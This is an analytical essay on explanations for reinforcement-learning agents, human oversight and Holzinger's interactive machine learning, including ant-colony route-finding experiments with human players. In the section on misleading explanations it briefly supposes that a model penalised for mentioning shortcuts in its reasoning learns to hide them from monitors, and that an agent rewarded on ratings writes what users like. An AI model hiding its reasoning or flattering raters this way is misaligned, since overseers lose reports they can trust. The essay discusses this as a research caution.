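When participants predicted the agent's actions, however, the group with both explanations did worst at three of the 14 points, and the group with none did best. One participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while others tried to take account of every map and bar. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement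 Learning* (2020), calls the combined explanation "far from a panacea" because of the mental effort it required. Explanations that help someone decide whether an agent is ready may therefore be wrong for an operator in the field.

More recent evidence gives stronger support for using explanations to find out why an agent failed. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of an agent that failed to make coffee in a game because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Each video came with four snapshots, and 37 of the participants also saw generated pictures of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly. The researchers made these pictures with a model trained on the agent's experience in reverse order, so that it predicted the earlier situation from the later one.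 In the forest example, the equivalent would be a picture of the same path with a thinner trunk across it.

People found the cause in 65% of cases with the pictures and 27% without them, while guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. People with the pictures took no longer and reported less mental effort despite having more to look at, which is evidence against measuring cognitive load by the size of an explanation. The researchers had deliberately trained the agent to be brittle, and the participants all knew that something was wrong. The study shows that explanations can help people diagnose a failure, but not that they help people notice one.

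The people who saw the pictures also trusted the system more, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios. Retzlaff and colleagues make building user trust the focus of the deployment phase, and they say the agent should deserve that trust and tell users its limits. But an operator who trusts a failing robot more because it explains its failures well may be slower to intervene.

Many studies measure only how people feel about explanations. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) gave average ratings of 4 to 4.75 to statements about how well they understood and could anticipate the agents. Outside RL, the 128 participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) rated their understanding of charts about AI models at 3.96 out of 5 with written explanations and 3.61 without, and their trust at 4.01 and 3.76. Such ratings aren't enough, because in Madumal and colleagues' results, what people felt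 they understood did not match what they could predict.

Even a prediction test can be too easy. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people used a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man to predict which action it would choose. This tests whether people can read the tree, but not whether they would spot a bad choice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is a better model for research on oversight. Its participants judge whether an AI's answers are correct, while the researchers control how often the AI is wrong. They know enough to follow an explanation but not to check the answer themselves, and the forest robot's end-user is in roughly the same position.

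None of these experiments follows an agent from development to deployment. They test single explanations in single tasks, and Retzlaff and colleagues illustrate the complete scheme only with their imagined robot. To test the whole scheme, researchers could have several teams build the same robot with and without it, then compare how many faults each team caught before release and how often operators stopped the robot in time.

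### Misleading explanations

Retzlaff and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the methods they recommend. A saliency map shows which parts of an image the model relied on but not how it used them, and viewers can easily read their own theory into it. If the map highlights a trunk, the forester may assume that the robot recognised an obstacle when it was reacting to the moss. They advise caution with saliency maps during evaluation, but list them without that warning among the methods for end-users, who are less able to detect the mistake.

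Many methods also work only on small models. An expert can check a policy summarised in ten blocks of code but would struggle to check one that fills a hundred. Researchers also often design explanations around their own idea of a good one, without asking the people who will use them. The survey calls for guidelines to correct this.

Language models seem to offer a way round these problems because they can explain themselves in ordinary words, and Retzlaff, Holzinger and colleagues mention several attempts to use them for this. But Milani and colleagues had already warned that explanations that are plausible but not valid can increase trust without justifying it.

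Training could make such explanations worse. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would then see an apparent improvement while the reasoning became less informative.

If developers train an agent to produce explanations that users rate as relevant, the agent may learn to write what users like to read. Developers can use ratings to choose between explanations, but they need a separate test of fidelity that the agent isn't rewarded for passing.

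### What oversight needs besides explanations

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a person to reduce an AI system's risks effectively. The person must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Explanations mainly help the person know enough about the situation, while a working stop button or manual control lets them change what happens.

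The plan for the forest robot conflicts with the third condition. Retzlaff and colleagues want the robot to work mostly alone and ask for help only when necessary. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar job, overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. A better explanation won't help an operator who has stopped paying attention. Shorter shifts might, but the scheme includes little about working conditions. It also doesn't address the fourth condition, which an operator might fail to meet if paid by the number of trees surveyed.

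The EDPS adds that people often lack the authority to overrule a system, or fear the consequences of overruling it if it turns out to have been right. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. In one study it cites, 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. The EDPS recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision, so it agrees with Retzlaff and colleagues that operators need such information. But it rejects the assumption that people and machines naturally make up for each other's weaknesses. That assumption is close to Retzlaff and colleagues' vision of a team in which the human brings experience and the robot brings strength, speed and precision.

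In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Maurice Chiodo and colleagues distinguish systems that a person only monitors, systems in which a person acts once at the end, and systems in which person and machine interact throughout. They argue that designers face an unavoidable trade-off between making a system technically explainable and making it clear who is legally responsible. They also warn against blaming the person in the loop for failures outside that person's control. Two-way explanations and learning from interventions make responsibility harder to assign, because the robot's developers, trainer and recent operators may all have shaped its behaviour before an accident.

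Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers several of these points. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid but does not prescribe any type of explanation. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

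## How the paper relates to Holzinger's interactive machine learning

Andreas Holzinger had argued for human involvement long before the survey, though for a narrower kind. In *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, Holzinger (2016) defined interactive machine learning (iML) as algorithms that interact with agents, which may be human, and improve their learning through the interaction. Holzinger, then at the Medical University of Graz, had medical data in mind. For a rare disease, there may be too few patient records for an algorithm to learn from without help. Doctors can often diagnose reliably without being able to state the rules they follow, and Holzinger hoped that algorithms could learn some of this skill by working with doctors.

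### A person inside the algorithm

Holzinger explains interactive machine learning (iML) by comparing it with three other ways of learning. In unsupervised learning, an algorithm looks for patterns in raw data. In supervised learning, people label the examples beforehand, and semi-supervised learning mixes labelled and unlabelled examples. In all three, people may check the results but don't step in while the algorithm learns. In iML they do, for instance by changing how the algorithm measures the similarity between two patients.

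Holzinger's definition of iML is stricter than the survey's use of "human-in-the-loop". According to Retzlaff and colleagues, a specialist who writes the forest robot's reward function and then leaves the robot to train is in the loop, but that specialist would not count under Holzinger's fourth way of learning. So iML matches the strong reading of the survey's thesis, in which people should guide the learning itself.

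The two works also differ on whether human involvement is temporary. In 2016 Holzinger described the ultimate goal as algorithms that learn "without any human-in-the-loop", and recommended iML because that goal seemed out of reach in medicine for the near future. The survey calls RL fundamentally human-in-the-loop, which makes human involvement permanent.

Holzinger traces iML to three older fields: RL, preference learning and active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples it wants a person to label. In one of the article's examples, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues had already combined RL with preference learning in a simulation of cancer treatment, where outcomes are hard to quantify but an expert can say which of two actions is preferable. The survey likewise argues for human feedback when a reward function is hard to define.

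### Can people shrink an impossible search?

Holzinger's boldest claim is that human judgment can cut down a search that would otherwise be intractable. Many of the problems in the article are NP-hard, which means that every known method for solving all cases takes impractically long as the cases grow. Holzinger writes that such a problem "reduces greatly in complexity" with a person's help. Taken literally, this is wrong, because NP-hardness describes a whole class of problems, including its worst cases, and a doctor's help doesn't change the class. A good hint can still lead to a good answer in a particular case, which is all Holzinger claims elsewhere in the article.

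Holzinger listed protein structure among the problems that "(still) require the human-in-the-loop" and pointed to Foldit, an online game whose players search for the shapes of proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments, with no player guiding the search. The problem's NP-hardness didn't prevent this, because the program only had to handle proteins like those found in nature.

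AlphaFold did depend on people, because it learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. But Holzinger distinguished supplying training data from iML, so the example has failed. The argument about rare diseases still holds, because they have no comparable collection of solved cases.

Two other examples are more convincing today. In the first, a technician might group the cars in a showroom by engine size and a mother of three by storage space, and the right grouping depends on what it is for. In the second, a hospital blurs or removes details from patient records before releasing them, until each record is identical to at least k − 1 others. Finding the best way to do this is a hard search problem, but deciding whether the result is safe also requires a guess about what an attacker already knows. Holzinger thinks a person familiar with the clinic and its surroundings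 can best make that guess. In both cases a person has to decide what counts as a good answer, and a faster search can't make that decision.

Holzinger admitted in 2016 that there was "little quantitative evidence" that iML worked well, and practically none on how the interaction improves an algorithm. Holzinger suggested that one reason was the difficulty of repeating such experiments, since researchers can copy an algorithm exactly but not a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a later systematic review, describes active learning and RLHF as well-developed and extensively researched fields. That research supports the general case for human feedback, but it provides little evidence on whether people can guide a search, because in both fields they mostly label examples or judge answers.

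### The ant experiments

Holzinger's group tested this with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once. Even 14 cities allow more than 3 billion different round trips. The group used a method in which simulated ants build round trips city by city and leave a trail of "pheromone" for later ants. In the version with the best evidence, an ant picks city j as its next stop with probability

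P(j) = (τⱼ / dⱼ²) / Σ (τₖ / dₖ²)

where d is the distance to a city, τ is the amount of pheromone on the way there, and the sum covers every city the ant has yet to visit. After each round, a little pheromone evaporates everywhere and the program adds more along the best trip. Good stretches thus attract more ants.

Holzinger, Plass and colleagues (2016), in *Towards interactive Machine Learning (iML)*, let a person pause the ants and change the pheromone by hand. On a map of 14 cities in Burma, 20 ants were unlikely to find the shortest trip in 250 rounds. Doubling the number of ants and rounds improved their chances. Human help did too. When a person stepped in four times to strengthen one stretch and weaken those around it, the ants had a "high probability" of success in 250 rounds. Holzinger and colleagues give no success rates. The strengthened stretch belonged to the known shortest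 trip, so the example shows that a correct hint helps, but not that people can come up with one.

In a follow-up, *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (2017), only the ants changed the pheromone, and the person set the probability of a move directly. Oddly, recommending a city could make an ant less likely to go there. In the worked example, an ant would have gone to city E 20% of the time without help. When the person recommends E with a probability of 10%, the ant goes there only 10% of the time, because an ant that doesn't follow the recommendation isn't allowed to choose E. The follow-up includes no measured comparison of the ants with and without human help.

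The group published a proper comparison in 2019, using a computer game called Traveling Snakesman. Twenty-six students played 95 games, steering a snake to eat all the apples on a map as fast as possible. The apples were the cities, and the players didn't realise they were influencing an algorithm. The ants completed five rounds at the start and five more after each apple. Whenever the snake went from one apple to the next, the program multiplied the pheromone on that stretch by 5. At the end it returned the shortest trip the ants had found. For each game, the group also ran the ants once without a player.

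Suppose an ant can go to a city 2 km away or one 3 km away, and both stretches have the same amount of pheromone. It chooses the nearer city 69% of the time. If the player has just travelled the longer stretch, the multiplier raises the ant's chance of choosing the farther city from 31% to 69%. Doubling the pheromone on that stretch instead would raise it only to 47%.

| Map | Average trip, ants alone (millions of game units) | Average trip, ants with a player | Difference |
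|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 | 4.38 | −2.5% |
| 2 | 36.28 | 35.84 | −1.2% |
| 3 | 44.25 | 43.23 | −2.3% |

The ants with a player also found shorter trips than the players did alone, so the combination beat both the person and the program. This is evidence for iML, and the players needed no training. But the gains were small, and the experiment used only three maps.

The group also chose the multiplier by trial and error. Doubling the pheromone had no significant effect, while multiplying it by more than 5 made the results worse because the players' mistakes counted for too much. If the group tuned the number on the same three maps, the table overstates what players would achieve on a new map. The group also treated the average of the ants-only runs as exact in its significance tests for each map. A test that allows for the variation in both sets of runs, calculated from the published averages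 and spreads, still gives clear results for maps 1 and 3, but only a borderline one for map 2 (p ≈ 0.045).

A more serious problem is that the experiment had no artificial player. A program that always moves to the nearest unvisited city also produces a reasonable trip, and earlier research cited by the group found that people make most of their moves to the nearest city. Strengthening that program's trip might have helped the ants just as much. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the ants benefited from human judgment or from any sensible suggestion.

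There is also little practical need for human help with maps of this kind. Holzinger and colleagues say human intuition works best with about 10 to 150 cities, and exact methods usually find the shortest trip through that many cities very quickly. For 14 cities, a textbook method needs about 3 million steps, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second. By 2004, mathematicians had found the shortest trip through 24,978 places in Sweden.

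### From open algorithms to good explanations

Holzinger's group called its approach a "glass box" because a person could look into the algorithm and change it while it ran. A person can do this with pheromone on a map, but a doctor can't interpret the millions of numbers in a neural network. Holzinger therefore turned in later work to explanations and how to measure their quality.

Interviewed for *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, an article from the Austrian Science Fund, Holzinger recalled proposing human intervention in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University about ten years earlier. The response was disappointing because researchers "wanted to make everything fully automatic". Holzinger credits European data protection law with changing minds, since someone whose loan application a computer rejects can now ask what criteria it used. The indifference can't have been universal,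 since TAMER dates from 2008 and Holzinger's own 2016 article cites several earlier studies of people training robots.

Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, uses "causability", a word modelled on "usability", for the quality of an explanation as a person experiences it. Explainability is a property of the machine, while causability depends on how well a particular expert understands the causes of a result in a particular situation. A saliency map has low causability if it leaves the forester unsure why the robot turned. Holzinger wants experts to be able to ask follow-up questions, such as what the system would have concluded if the cells in a tissue sample had been slightly bigger.

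Holzinger, André Carrington and Heimo Müller proposed the System Causability Scale in 2020 to measure causability. Users rate ten statements about an explanation. The scale is quick to use and can reveal that an explanation is confusing. But it measures what people think they understand, so a high score would need support from a prediction test like the one Madumal and colleagues used.

The wish for transparency also changed over time. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, had urged researchers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read instead. Holzinger rejects this because it would require giving up the methods that currently perform best. The survey takes a position between the two, with readable models during development and added explanations later.

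### What changed in the survey

The forest robot also came out of Holzinger's earlier work. The survey's four Vienna authors all contributed to a 2022 article on human-centred AI in farming and forestry, and Holzinger led another that year on the challenges of AI in forests. The link to Canada is older, since Holzinger has been a visiting professor at Amii since 2019. Retzlaff and colleagues cite eight works led by Holzinger, including the forestry articles and the paper on the causability scale. They cite neither the 2016 definition of iML nor the ant experiments, so the survey leaves out the group's own measured example of people improving an algorithm while it runs.

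Holzinger's belief in expertise carries over to the survey almost unchanged. Retzlaff and colleagues conclude that an expert's years of experience can make an agent more robust and easier to explain, much as Holzinger had hoped to use doctors' unspoken knowledge. People use that expertise very differently, though. In the ant experiments they nudge a search whose goal somebody else has set, while in the survey they define the problem, teach the agent, decide whether it is ready and work beside it.

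Explanations matter more in the survey because of this wider role. The snake players helped the ants without an explanation and without knowing the ants existed. They could see the whole map, and a bad suggestion did little harm because the ants could ignore it. A forester who has to approve a robot can't see what the robot has learned and may be responsible for what it does next. The experiment is therefore evidence against a general claim that people must understand an algorithm to help it, but not against the survey's case for explanations when people have to judge an agent.

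Holzinger has since become more cautious about how much people can oversee. In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, an editorial for a special issue on AI in the life sciences, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) conclude that complete oversight "may no longer be viable in certain contexts" because modern systems are so complex. They still think that well-chosen human interventions and trustworthy design can preserve safety and accountability. These conclusions are their judgment, not experimental results. In 2016 Holzinger wanted people in the loop because algorithms could not manage without them, but he and his colleagues now ask what people can still do when AI may outpace their understanding.
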